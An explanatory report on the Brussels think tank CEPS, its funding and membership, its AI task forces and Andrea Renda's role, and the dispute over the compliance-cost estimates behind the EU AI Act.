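# The Centre for European Policy Studies and its work on EU AI regulation

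## What CEPS is, who pays for it and how it takes part in EU lawmaking

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels that researches the policies of the European Union and hosts debates about them. It dates from 1983, and its first director was the historian Peter Ludlow. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a paper from the French government's planning office, links CEPS's origins to the building of the single market. The Centre for European Policy (cep) in Freiburg and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) are separate institutes with similar names.

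Karel Lannoo has been chief executive of CEPS since 2000. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, a former European commissioner from Poland, has chaired the board since September 2023 (CEPS, 2023). According to CEPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the institute had 81 staff and issued 201 publications in 2025, on subjects from capital markets to migration and defence. Its work on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, has come mainly from its Global Governance, Regulation, Innovation and the Digital Economy (GRID) unit, which has about thirty people. Andrea Renda, an economist of law, leads GRID and has also been CEPS's Director of Research since November 2023.

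### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. For a major law, it first publishes an outline of its plans for comment, then runs a public consultation. Meanwhile, its staff write an impact assessment, in which they define the problem, compare several ways of dealing with it against a baseline of doing nothing new, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. They often pay consultancies and research institutes to supply evidence. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission, reviews the draft and can send it back for more work. The Commission calls these procedures "Better Regulation", a term that also covers the evaluation of laws already in force.

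The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each works out its own amendments. Their negotiators then agree on a common text in private, with the Commission present, and the law passes once both institutions have voted for it. The AI Act took about three years, from the proposal in April 2021 to adoption in spring 2024. It entered into force that August, but technical standards and Commission guidelines still had to supply much of the detail.

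The AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Its main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, and those that serve as safety parts of products like medical devices. The provider must control the system's risks and the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs, and make sure a person can supervise it. The provider also needs a quality management system (documented procedures for meeting the requirements) and must put the AI system through a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before selling it. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. A separate chapter, which was not in the Commission's original proposal, covers general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into many different products.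 In 2026 the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules.

A think tank can take part in this process at almost any stage. Before there is a proposal, its researchers can sit on the Commission's expert groups, answer the consultation, or win the contract for a study used in the impact assessment. Later they can brief members of the Parliament, write studies for its committees and publish advice on the text. They can hold meetings between officials and companies at any time. Early involvement probably matters more, because later participants are amending an existing text. CEPS has used most of these routes on AI. It ran a task force in 2018, Renda sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, and CEPS led the cost study behind the 2021 proposal.

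Blum counts around 700 think tanks in the EU's transparency register, about a hundred of them based in Brussels, and names CEPS among those that mainly try to influence the Commission. He warns that think tanks' influence is hard to measure. CEPS acknowledges this about its own work, calling a direct causal link between a think tank's idea and a law "elusive".

### Renda and the theory of impact assessment

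Renda had spent much of his career on the procedure described above before he turned to AI. L&E LAB's *Prof. Andrea Renda*, a profile at LUISS university in Rome, lists a doctorate in law and economics from Rotterdam, a 2006 book on impact assessment in the EU and a 2011 book on the use of economics in regulatory analysis. From 2006 to 2009 he coordinated a Commission-funded research network on the subject. He was lead author of a study on assessing the costs and benefits of regulation for the Commission's Secretariat-General, and led three studies for its industry department that added up the cumulative cost of EU rules. He has also judged the Commission's system from outside: European Sources Online lists his 2015 report on the new Better Regulation package, under the title *Too good to be true?*

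CEPS's *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world* (2025) shows what he thinks a good assessment must do. It is the prospectus for a task force that he organises with the economist J. Scott Marcus, and its questions for participants imply a fairly clear standard. Every proposal should have an assessment; according to the prospectus, many arrive without one, often on grounds of urgency. The assessment should be neutral between the options, have enough evidence for its conclusions and draw on a consultation open to all sides. It should also plan for data collection, so that someone can later check whether the law worked, and spare firms, especially small ones, unnecessary burdens. Other questions in the prospectus are whether the Regulatory Scrutiny Board is an adequate control on quality, and whether it is a problem that the Commission gets to "grade its own homework" when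 it evaluates laws already in force.

Two further ideas go beyond the official method. One is to look at regulation from the position of the firm or person who must comply, considering all the laws that apply to them together instead of one at a time. The other is "quantum policymaking", Renda's term for what CEPS describes as a mix of foresight, multi-criteria policymaking and adaptive regulation. Multi-criteria analysis scores options against several goals without converting everything into money. This matters for a law like the AI Act because firms bear its costs in euros, while many of its benefits are protections of fundamental rights.

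### Where the money comes from

CEPS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the organisation as a think tank "without structural long-term funding" that relies on EU research projects and tenders, foundations, and private support for task forces and special projects. The funding breakdown for 2025 excludes money that CEPS passes on to project partners.

| Source of income, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
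| European Commission research grants | 27.4% |
| European Commission tenders | 8.4% |
| Tenders from other EU institutions | 5.2% |
| European Parliament framework contracts | 4.8% |
| Foundation grants | 16.2% |
| Membership fees | 13.5% |
| Projects for private organisations | 11.7% |
| Event sponsorship and fees | 6.9% |
| Projects for national governments | 3.0% |
| Projects for international institutions | 2.9% |

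The four EU lines in the chart add up to 45.8% of income, although the text beside it gives "just over 40%". The EU share was also above 40% in 2023, when corporate and institutional membership fees brought in 17.3%. The share from membership fees has fallen since. Membership, private projects and events together now provide just under a third of income. This is a rough upper limit on what industry pays directly, since not all members are companies.

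CEPS has about 160 members. The 2025 list includes Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, along with banks, oil companies, law firms and several of the lobbying consultancies that work for such clients. It also includes the Danish Trade Union Confederation, the Danish Refugee Council, eleven national governments' permanent representations to the EU, and the management centre of CEN-CENELEC, the organisations that write European technical standards, including those for the AI Act. A standard corporate membership costs €15,000 a year and a premium one €30,000. The premium package includes four briefings a year, free access to task forces, and places for ten guests and one speaker at the Ideas Lab, CEPS's two-day annual conference in Brussels, where officials, politicians, companies and researchers debate EU policy. CEPS held 105 events in 2025. Many of its events are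 free and open to anyone who registers. Sponsors pay for some, and CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group and CEPS member, paid for at least one.

### How a task force works

A CEPS task force is a closed working group whose members pay to take part. The 2025 prospectus on digital law describes the standard model. CEPS picks a subject and invites companies, trade associations, NGOs, academics and officials to a series of meetings, in this case four full-day workshops. Each organisation may send up to two people to a session. Outside experts open the discussion, and members can submit written material, which should be "objective and fact-based but not necessarily neutral". Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

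The CEPS researchers who serve as rapporteurs then write the report, drawing on the discussions and their own research. They send the draft to the members for comment and publish it under their own responsibility. The report carries a standard disclaimer that members contributed to the drafting but do not necessarily endorse the conclusions. The rapporteurs have the final say over the text, but readers cannot tell which sentences began as a company's comment on the draft.

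CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice for the second meeting of its 2018 task force on AI, lists fees of €1,500 for corporate members of CEPS, €5,000 for non-members, €500 for small firms and industry associations, and €300 for civil society groups and academics. In 2025 non-member companies still paid €5,000, while ordinary corporate members paid €2,500 and academics and policymakers paid nothing. These fees are small for a large company, and the low rate for NGOs suggests that CEPS wanted them to take part. For an NGO, sparing someone for a whole series of meetings was probably a bigger obstacle than the fee.

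### The argument over funding

Critics make two separate charges, that money buys access to officials and that it shapes what the researchers conclude. The evidence for the first is fairly good, because CEPS advertises access. The web version of CEPS's *Annual Report 2025* offers members "direct interaction with EU decision-makers" in formal and informal settings. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department that went on to draft the AI Act, spoke at the second meeting of the 2018 task force, which was open only to task force members. A company could also ask Viola's department for a meeting directly, as large ones do. A seat on the task force was a little different because it let the company join a discussion among experts as a participant rather than a petitioner.

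The charge that funders influence CEPS's conclusions is older and harder to prove. *Transparency unthinkable?* (2005), a survey of Brussels think tanks by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, found that CEPS would name its funders but not disclose how much they gave. Its "Inner Circle" members, including BP, paid €30,000 a year. The watchdog asked how likely such an institute was to recommend anything its corporate members could not accept. A CEPS spokesperson replied that it had about 115 corporate funders, "so not one of them can claim ownership over us". The survey was good evidence of poor disclosure, though disclosure has since improved. The suspicion of bias was reasonable, but the survey gave no examples of it.

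The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, from March 2018, did give examples, and Renda is the main one. Google began funding CEPS in 2014, while the Commission was investigating the company under competition law. In January 2015 Renda opened his remarks at a European Parliament forum on internet monopolies by asking "What Internet monopolies?", and three months later he published a paper disputing the case against Google for favouring its own products. In 2017 a CEPS fellow who had worked in Google's public affairs team wrote a paper praising the jobs that technology companies create. Renda also held the Google Chair for Digital Innovation at the College of Europe in Bruges from 2017 to 2020, while he ran the AI task force and sat on the Commission's expert group.

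This evidence shows the order of events and the ties between the parties, but not that Google's money changed anyone's mind. To judge that, one would want to know what the same people wrote before 2014. A company may well join an institute because it already likes what the researchers think. Blum similarly argues that researchers often approach foundations with projects of their own choosing, so any bias arises in aggregate, from which projects get funded. This seems the most plausible version of the criticism, and it applies to think tanks generally. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The Lobby Network* (2021) describes a web of think tanks and other third parties that amplify the message of big technology companies. The Good Lobby, summarising an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, puts the spending of Google, Microsoft and Meta on leading Brussels think tanks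 at more than €7 million in 2023.

CEPS has rules to protect its research from funders' influence. Its integrity statement, *Independence of research*, says that the institute takes no positions of its own and that its researchers speak for themselves. Members may not determine findings, recommendations or the agenda of meetings, and no research contract may fix its results in advance. Every year, staff declare to the chair of the board their outside work and pay. No corporate donor may account for more than 2.5% of annual income. These rules are sensible protection against pressure from a single client, but they do less to protect against interests that funders share, because the cap applies to each company separately and half a dozen technology firms can want the same thing. Although members may not set the agenda, the benefits they pay for include "input on CEPS research priorities".

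CEPS depends far more on public money than on any industry, but the Commission has interests too. The Commission alone supplied 35.8% of CEPS's income in 2025, about fourteen times the maximum share allowed from a company, and there is no cap for public funders. Several members of the board that supervises CEPS's independence are former commissioners. Blum suggests that EU funding may help to explain why Brussels think tanks as a group lean towards more integration. However, CEPS's integrity statement expressly allows its researchers to criticise EU institutions, and Renda does so in his prospectus, at least on procedure.

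The type of funding matters more than the total. Most of the Commission's share is research grants, which CEPS has to win in open competition and which give the officials drafting a particular law little influence over CEPS. Tenders for policy studies give them more, because the department that wants to legislate sets the question, pays for the study and may hire CEPS again the next year. Such tenders made up only 8.4% of CEPS's income in 2025, but the cost study for the AI Act was this kind of work.

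## The task forces on AI and the Commission's expert group

Renda chaired a CEPS task force on AI that met four times in 2018, and CEPS published his report on 15 February 2019. Two months earlier, the High-Level Expert Group, the outside experts who advised the Commission on AI, had released draft ethics guidelines for comment. Renda, who was a member of the group, used much of his report to criticise the group's draft.

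CEPS lists 39 task force members besides Renda, and 31 of them worked for companies, trade associations or consultancies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Intel, SAP and Spotify. The others were mainly researchers and people from EU institutions. No consumer group, trade union or campaigning organisation joined, despite the reduced fee. The 26 guest speakers were more varied and included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Toby Walsh and an assistant to the head of the Commission department that later drafted the AI Act. A member of the justice commissioner's private office spoke at the last meeting, according to CEPS's *4th Meeting of the Task Force Artificial Intelligence*.

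Renda described a global race in which Europe was struggling to keep up. China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was gathering training data by intrusive means such as facial recognition. The United States left most of the work to its technology companies and universities. He expected neither country to lead on global rules for AI, and thought only a united EU could. He advised Europe to compete selectively, trying to lead in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and finance, and catching up in cybersecurity and defence for strategic reasons. In consumer services, he expected it to remain behind American and Chinese companies whatever it did.

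### What the 2018 task force recommended

The report has 44 recommendations, and its central one is to sort principles for AI into three levels. "Lawful AI" meets obligations that already follow from EU law, such as protecting privacy and human dignity. "Responsible AI" also follows good practice, for instance by being explainable and having a human who answers for what the system does. "Sustainable AI" goes further and serves the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030 on matters like climate, education and decent work. Renda argued that a developer who reads a flat list of values cannot tell which systems are illegal. He thought enforcing the whole list would cause "massive over-regulation", while enforcing none of it would reduce the list to wishful thinking. He therefore wanted the required level to depend on the use. Lawful AI would be enough for most products,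 while public authorities would buy only sustainable AI.

The scheme's treatment of unintentional discrimination was weak. Renda limited the first level's ban on discrimination to systems designed to discriminate. A system that discriminated by accident would expose its maker to liability but would not be unlawful. He wanted to avoid discouraging innovation, but bias in machine learning usually arises unintentionally from the data, and EU equality law already covered unintentional discrimination.

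On regulation in general, CEPS's task force preferred "monitored self-regulation", in which the Commission would publish guidelines, watch the market and step in only if companies ignored the guidelines. The task force found insufficient grounds for public certification or mandatory standards. Renda argued that it was too early to tell how the market would develop, and that early standards could lock the industry into poor technology. He also thought that companies were already checking themselves, and named SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Google, Telefónica and IBM, which all had staff on the task force, as firms willing to go beyond existing principles.

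Renda advised preparing new rules with the same methods as in his "quantum policymaking", including foresight and multi-criteria analysis. He also wanted the Commission to try out rules and products in regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which firms test new products under supervision. British financial regulators were already using sandboxes, and the AI Act later provided for them.

For harm to consumers, Renda recommended "relative strict liability". Victims would not have to prove that a company was at fault, but the company could escape liability in some cases, such as when it could not have foreseen the damage. His example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The cause could have been the sensor, the car, Uber's software or the inattentive safety driver, and a victim can hardly be expected to find out which. He suggested making one company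 liable to the victim and letting it recover the money from its suppliers. He thought existing EU product liability law was largely adequate but needed clarification.

Most of his recommendations on data aimed to make more of it available. He wanted governments to open their datasets and the EU to fund techniques that let firms analyse personal data without exposing it. He advised against stricter rules on access to privately held data. He was also cautious about new oversight bodies, and agreed with the Commission that the European Parliament's idea of an EU agency for AI was premature. He did want one new institution, provisionally called "Mission IT", which would have coordinated research and training and kept the ethics guidelines up to date.

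### The expert group and Renda's part in it

The Commission chose the expert group's 52 members from about 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The European Commission (2018) set the group's first meeting for 27 June that year. Unlike a think tank's task force, the group had a formal role in lawmaking. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists helping the Commission prepare legislative proposals among its tasks. Industry was again the largest bloc, though smaller than in the CEPS task forces. Commissioner Thierry Breton (2022) put the final membership at 23 from industry, 17 from academia and ten from civil society and public bodies in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*.

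The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines were voluntary and came with a checklist for developers to try out. In June 2019 the group added 33 recommendations on policy and investment, covering regulation, research funding, skills and data.

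Andrea Renda's profile on the OECD's AI policy site confirms that he belonged to the expert group but does not describe his contribution. The group issued the guidelines collectively, noting that its members supported the overall framework but not necessarily every statement. However, Renda had set out his own views in the task force report while the group was still revising its draft.

| The task force's criticism of the draft, February 2019 | The group's final guidelines, April 2019 |
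|---|---|
| "Do good" should not be a core principle | The group dropped it |
| Ten requirements are too many and overlap (the view of some members) | Seven requirements |
| Legal duties need a level of their own | "Lawful" became one of three components, but the guidelines do not explain the legal duties |
| The requirements need a ranking | No ranking: all seven are equally important |
| Sustainability is treated too narrowly, and the Sustainable Development Goals are missing | A requirement on societal and environmental well-being, with a mention of the goals |
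| "Design for all" should not be a general requirement | Universal design stayed, as part of the fairness requirement |

The group thus moved towards the task force's positions on several points, but not on the ranking that Renda cared about most. He may have argued for these changes in the group's meetings. Or he may already have known how the group's text would change when he wrote the report, since he says he followed the structure the group was adopting. At least three of the task force's guest speakers (Floridi, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence) also sat on the group. Hundreds of other people and organisations also commented on the draft.

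### From levels of principle to classes of risk

The task force report most resembles the AI Act in its idea that the rules should depend on how a system is used. Renda's levels sort principles by how binding they are, while the Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. The two schemes overlap only in his recommendation that different uses should have to reach different levels.

The expert group came much closer to the Act in June 2019, when it asked the Commission to distinguish classes of risk and to regulate more strictly where harm was more likely or more serious. This resembles the task force's recommendation, but the group did not credit CEPS and based its request on proportionality and precaution, both long-established principles of EU law.

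The Commission then published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document on possible legislation, in February 2020. The White Paper cited the expert group for the seven requirements and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, for grading by risk. The German body had proposed five levels in October 2019, from no regulation to a complete ban. The European Commission itself suggested a simpler approach, in which binding rules would generally apply only where both the sector and the particular use were risky. In its April 2021 proposal, it moved to the graded structure that the Act has now. The proposal again cited the expert group's guidelines, this time as the origin of the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither document cited the task force report.

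The ban on social scoring has a similar history, with the task force one of several groups that raised the issue. CEPS's report lists social credit scores among "borderline" uses, although Renda writes in it that the EU should rule them out. The expert group's draft had raised the scoring of citizens as a critical concern in December 2018, before the report came out, and the group called for a ban on mass scoring in June 2019. The Commission's White Paper proposed no bans, but its 2021 proposal included one on social scoring by public authorities.

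The Commission did the opposite of what the task force had advised on binding rules. It made requirements and conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems without waiting to see whether voluntary guidelines worked. The most likely reason is political, as Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, had promised in July 2019 to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.

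### The sustainability argument

Renda cared a great deal about the Sustainable Development Goals. He called the link between AI and the goals the only big element missing from the Commission's December 2018 plan for AI, and thought this link could set the EU's approach apart. He cited two earlier examples of the idea, a French government report by Cédric Villani that had called for more ecological AI and a March 2018 statement by the Commission's ethics advisers that listed sustainability among its principles. The expert group's draft had also mentioned the environment, under the duty to do no harm.

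The argument lost influence after the group made well-being a separate requirement in April 2019. The Commission's White Paper repeated all seven requirements, citing the group, but left the environment out of the duties it envisaged for high-risk systems. The 2021 proposal included environmental sustainability only as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. The final Act keeps those codes and adds a duty on providers of general-purpose models to document energy use. This is weaker than the expert group's list suggested, but quite close to the task force's advice. Renda had never wanted to oblige private companies to build AI for the common good, but he had proposed requiring it in public procurement, which the Act does not do.

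Renda extended the argument to research policy. He joined the Commission's advisory group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation (ESIR), and his OECD profile now lists him as its vice chair. The task force report had already borrowed ESIR's ideas about organising research around social goals. A later ESIR paper on "Industry 5.0", with Renda as first-named author, argued that automation and efficiency were too narrow an aim for industrial policy, and that Europe should use digital technology to cut environmental damage and improve working life. Commission staff had published their own "Industry 5.0" paper in January 2021, so the idea already had official support.

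### The task force on AI and cybersecurity

CEPS started another task force in autumn 2019, led by Lorenzo Pupillo, the head of its cybersecurity work. The task force's early work included a review of the expert group's trial checklist by Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. Pupillo and colleagues asked, among other things, whether the checklist's questions suited different levels of risk, whether small firms could use them and whether they would hinder industry.

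*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, the final report by Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues (2021), lists 17 private organisations, eight EU institutions, five universities and think tanks, and two civil society groups as participants. Microsoft, Huawei and McAfee took part, as did Wavestone, CEPS's partner in the cost study for the AI Act. Lucilla Sioli, a senior official in the Commission department responsible for the Act, was an invited speaker. One of the civil society groups, the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis, contributed to the chapter on privacy.

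The report makes 17 recommendations, some on using AI for cybersecurity and others on protecting AI systems from attack. It recommends that standards aim for "reliable" rather than "trustworthy" AI, criticising the expert group's preferred term. The report argues that trusting a system means handing over a task with little or no supervision, which is unwise when the system may have unknown weaknesses. It also asks companies to keep records of data, training and testing, and suggests limits on publishing research that attackers could use.

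Their most demanding idea was a "suitability test" before an organisation puts an AI system into use. The organisation would weigh the system's value against how easily someone could attack it and how much damage would follow, and ask whether something other than AI would do the job. Some members objected that testing every system would stifle innovation. The report kept the recommendation and recorded the objection in a footnote, as it did for three others. The footnotes show where companies or other members disagreed but do not name them. The Act has no equivalent test. A provider must manage the risks of a high-risk system but need not show that AI was necessary.

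The recommendations probably came too late to affect the Commission's proposal. CEPS announced the report in a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence and cybersecurity* (2021), dated 21 April, the day the Commission published the proposal. The full text followed on 28 May. By then the authors had added comments on the draft law. They supported its security requirements for high-risk systems but wanted it to explain more clearly the further steps needed to meet them. They also warned that the rules would fail unless regulators had enough money and expertise, as had happened in some countries with data protection.

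Parliament and the Council could still act on such comments, and they did change Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission's draft required measures to "prevent and control" attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Pupillo and colleagues had recommended mechanisms that detect an attack under way and trigger a fallback plan, and an incident response plan. The final article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The additions match the recommendation well, but they are also standard practice. The US standards agency NIST had made detection and response two of the five functions in its 2014 cybersecurity framework.

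## The cost study behind the AI Act and the dispute over its figures

In 2020, while the cybersecurity task force was still at work, the Commission hired CEPS to help assess the law it was planning. CEPS's project page, *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the work under a framework contract, a standing agreement through which DG CONNECT, the Commission department drafting the Act, orders evidence for its impact assessments. Renda led the project, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone as CEPS's partners. He was estimating the cost of requirements derived from the guidelines of an expert group he had sat on.

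*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence that AI can harm fundamental rights and safety, compared policies in seven countries, analysed the replies to the Commission's White Paper and estimated what compliance would cost. It found that no country had yet attempted a comprehensive law on AI.

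The replies included 6,667 answers to open questions and 408 position papers. The definition of high-risk AI was the main concern in many papers, and at least 74 called it unclear or in need of improvement. Businesses that commented on the definition of AI itself mostly thought it too broad, while academics and NGOs mostly thought it too narrow. At least 23% of the papers broadly supported the planned requirements and at least 12% opposed them. Up to 84% did not explicitly mention costs, and the Commission later reported that more than three quarters of companies had not raised them. This is weak evidence that companies expected low costs, because the requirements existed only in outline at the time.

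### How the study estimated the cost

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which originated in the Netherlands to measure paperwork. The analyst divides a legal duty into tasks, estimates how many minutes each one takes, multiplies the time by an hourly wage, and adds the cost of purchases and extra staff. The team took its times from German government tables and applied them to a reference system costing €170,000 to develop, roughly the middle of a price range on software companies' websites. They wanted to express compliance costs as a percentage of development costs, so they counted a system twice as expensive as two systems.

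| Requirement | Study's estimate per system | Did the Commission count it as a cost to the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, it assigned this to the user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, it treated this as normal business |
| Total | €29,277 | |

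Robustness and accuracy was the most expensive requirement. The team allowed 4,750 minutes for tasks such as calculating accuracy measures and testing the system against adversarial examples, which comes to €2,533 at €32 an hour. They added €5,000 for outside security testing and €3,200 for a twentieth of a data scientist's working year. Across all five requirements, 343 hours of work cost €10,977, and purchases and extra staff bring the total to €29,277, or 17.2% of the cost of the system.

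That total applies to a company that does none of the required work already. The team applied a business-as-usual factor, which subtracts what companies would spend even without the law. They had no direct data on this spending, so they ranked sectors by how intensively each uses data. They assumed that IT companies, at the top of the ranking, already did half of the required work, and that many other sectors would come close to that level by 2025. The average saving rose from 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, which lowered the cost per system to €18,629, or 11%. Some reduction is clearly right, but a company that handles a lot of data does not necessarily have people supervising its AI systems.

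To extend its estimate from one system to the whole EU, the team used two market forecasts of EU spending on AI in 2025, €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion, and assumed that 10% would go to high-risk systems. This gave a compliance cost of €347 million to €726 million for 2025, not including conformity assessment. An outside assessment of one system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, and if every high-risk system needed one, the upper total for 2025 would double to €1.45 billion.

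The 10% share was the weakest input. Renda and colleagues presented it as an assumption and wrote that the true share was unknown and would depend on how the law defined high risk. The hourly wage was also doubtful. It was Eurostat's reference rate for the information and communication sector, and most experts at an October 2020 workshop thought it too low for AI specialists, but the team kept it. Doubling it for the timed tasks alone would have added almost €11,000 per system. The team also left out the income that a company loses while it waits for certification, and it excluded the fees of outside lawyers and consultants because these vary so much between companies.

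### What the Commission did with the figures

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) reproduces all five amounts but counts only three of them towards the provider's costs. The Commission assigned human oversight to the companies and authorities that use the system, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It treated robustness and accuracy as part of normal business, because a company already has to make sure that its product works. These two items made up 63% of the study's total. The other three come to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. It then took off about a third for business as usual and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

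Each of these steps is defensible, but together they make the law look cheaper than it is. The Commission's total leaves out the cost of supervision, which users carry out and pay for. When a provider sells one system to many users, each of them pays. The Commission also seems to have subtracted some of the same work twice. It removed robustness as normal business, then reduced the remaining costs by a third. That reduction closely matches the study's average for all five requirements, which already allowed for the testing that companies do anyway.

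The Commission described €6,000 to €7,000 as "roughly 4-5%" of €170,000, although the correct range is 3.5% to 4.1%. It applied the 4-5% to the higher forecast of AI spending, which gave about €3 billion if the law covered all AI. It then assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. With the study's 10% share of high-risk systems, the Commission's method gives about €300 million, compared with the study's upper estimate of €726 million.

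The Regulatory Scrutiny Board noticed that the two sets of figures differed. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's reviews. In December 2020 the Board gave the draft assessment a negative opinion. The draft did not make clear how the law would fit with planned liability rules, said too little about the content of the policy options, and did not show how large the costs would be for regulated systems or whether they would keep small firms out of the market. The Commission resubmitted the draft in February 2021. The Board approved it in March but said it still did not justify its cost estimates or give their sources. It asked the Commission to explain in detail how and why its estimates differed from those in CEPS's study. The published assessment names the study as its source and gives a reason for setting aside each of the two items,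 so a reader with both documents can work out the difference.

The Board attached a table of the law's costs and benefits. The table gives the costs in euros per system but lists every benefit as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable". Renda recommends multi-criteria analysis for this kind of mismatch.

### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher estimate. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry US think tank. Mueller put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report, and predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

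Mueller said he had worked from the Commission's impact assessment, but his figures came from the supporting study. The table below reconstructs his total from the study's upper estimates for the EU, in millions of euros.

| Year | All AI systems, no business-as-usual factor | 10% of systems, with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,661 | 241 |
| 2022 | 3,829 | 345 |
| 2023 | 5,510 | 479 |
| 2024 | 7,929 | 630 |
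| 2025 | 11,410 | 726 |
| Total | about 31,300 | about 2,400 |

Mueller's figure for 2025 is close to the study's but slightly lower. CEPS's rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (September 2021), suggests that he multiplied the upper forecast of AI investment by 17%, which gives €30.9 billion. Either way, he applied the cost of the high-risk requirements to all AI, although most systems would not have to meet them.

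CEPS objected that the €31.3 billion estimate counted all AI systems and left out the business-as-usual factor. The first error matters far more, because limiting the law to 10% of systems cuts the total to €3.1 billion, while the business-as-usual factor takes off only another €0.7 billion. The remaining €2.4 billion does not include conformity assessment. Adding it brings the study's five-year total to €4.4 billion, assuming that every high-risk system needs an outside examination, but the Commission's proposal let most providers check their own systems. The high-risk requirements ultimately did not apply in any of those five years.

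Mueller defended his estimate to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. He called the 10% share arbitrary and pointed out that regulators could add to the list of high-risk uses later. By his count, the sectors on the list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS and the Commission replied that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not all of it. In education, for example, the high-risk uses in the proposal were assessing students and deciding who gets a place.

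Mueller was right that the 10% was arbitrary, and CEPS acknowledged that researchers could reasonably challenge it. However, his 35% does not support his €31 billion. If 35% of AI spending had gone to high-risk systems, the study's upper figures would give €11 billion over the five years, or €8.5 billion with the business-as-usual factor. The 35% is also a poor guide to the true share because it measures the output of whole sectors. The Commission based its 5% to 15% on little more than the argument that high-risk uses are exceptional, and neither side had counted actual systems.

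The share also depends on how companies respond to the law. Some of the companies that Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid high-risk products altogether. This would reduce the total cost of compliance, but only because companies had given up on products that might have been useful.

The Commission also told Tech Monitor that testing systems for accuracy and robustness is already business as usual for companies, which do it in order to sell them. Mueller answered that, if so, there was no need for the law. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. Both of the Commission's claims can be true, since a testing requirement adds little cost for companies that already test and changes the behaviour of those that do not. The costs then fall mainly on the companies that the law is trying to change, and an average across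 all companies does not show how much they pay.

In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson reviewed both the Commission's analysis and the Center's criticism in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* They looked at costs to individual organisations and left the economy-wide total for later. They insisted on treating the study and the impact assessment as separate sources because the Commission had excluded some of the study's costs. They noted that the Center had missed this. CEPS made the same complaint and added that Mueller cited page numbers that do not exist in the Commission's document.

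### What a small company would pay

Mueller's other widely repeated figure was that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its annual profits. The main expense is the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set up the system and get one product assessed, and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

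CEPS thought that Mueller had probably reached €400,000 by adding the €330,000 and the €71,400. The Commission instead told Tech Monitor that the number was one expert's maximum for a company with 100 employees, based on the medical device industry. That expert was Koen Cobbaert of Philips, whose estimates underlie the study's figures. The study gives his upper total for a company of that size as €401,450, which is the sum of the two amounts. Mueller quoted those two amounts when he defended the €400,000, so CEPS was probably right about how he reached it.

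The study also includes an estimate for a company of 50 people, the size Mueller had in mind. Without an existing quality management system, the company would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. This is less than €400,000 but still a serious expense for a company of that size. The estimate includes outside audits, which the proposal did not require for most high-risk systems.

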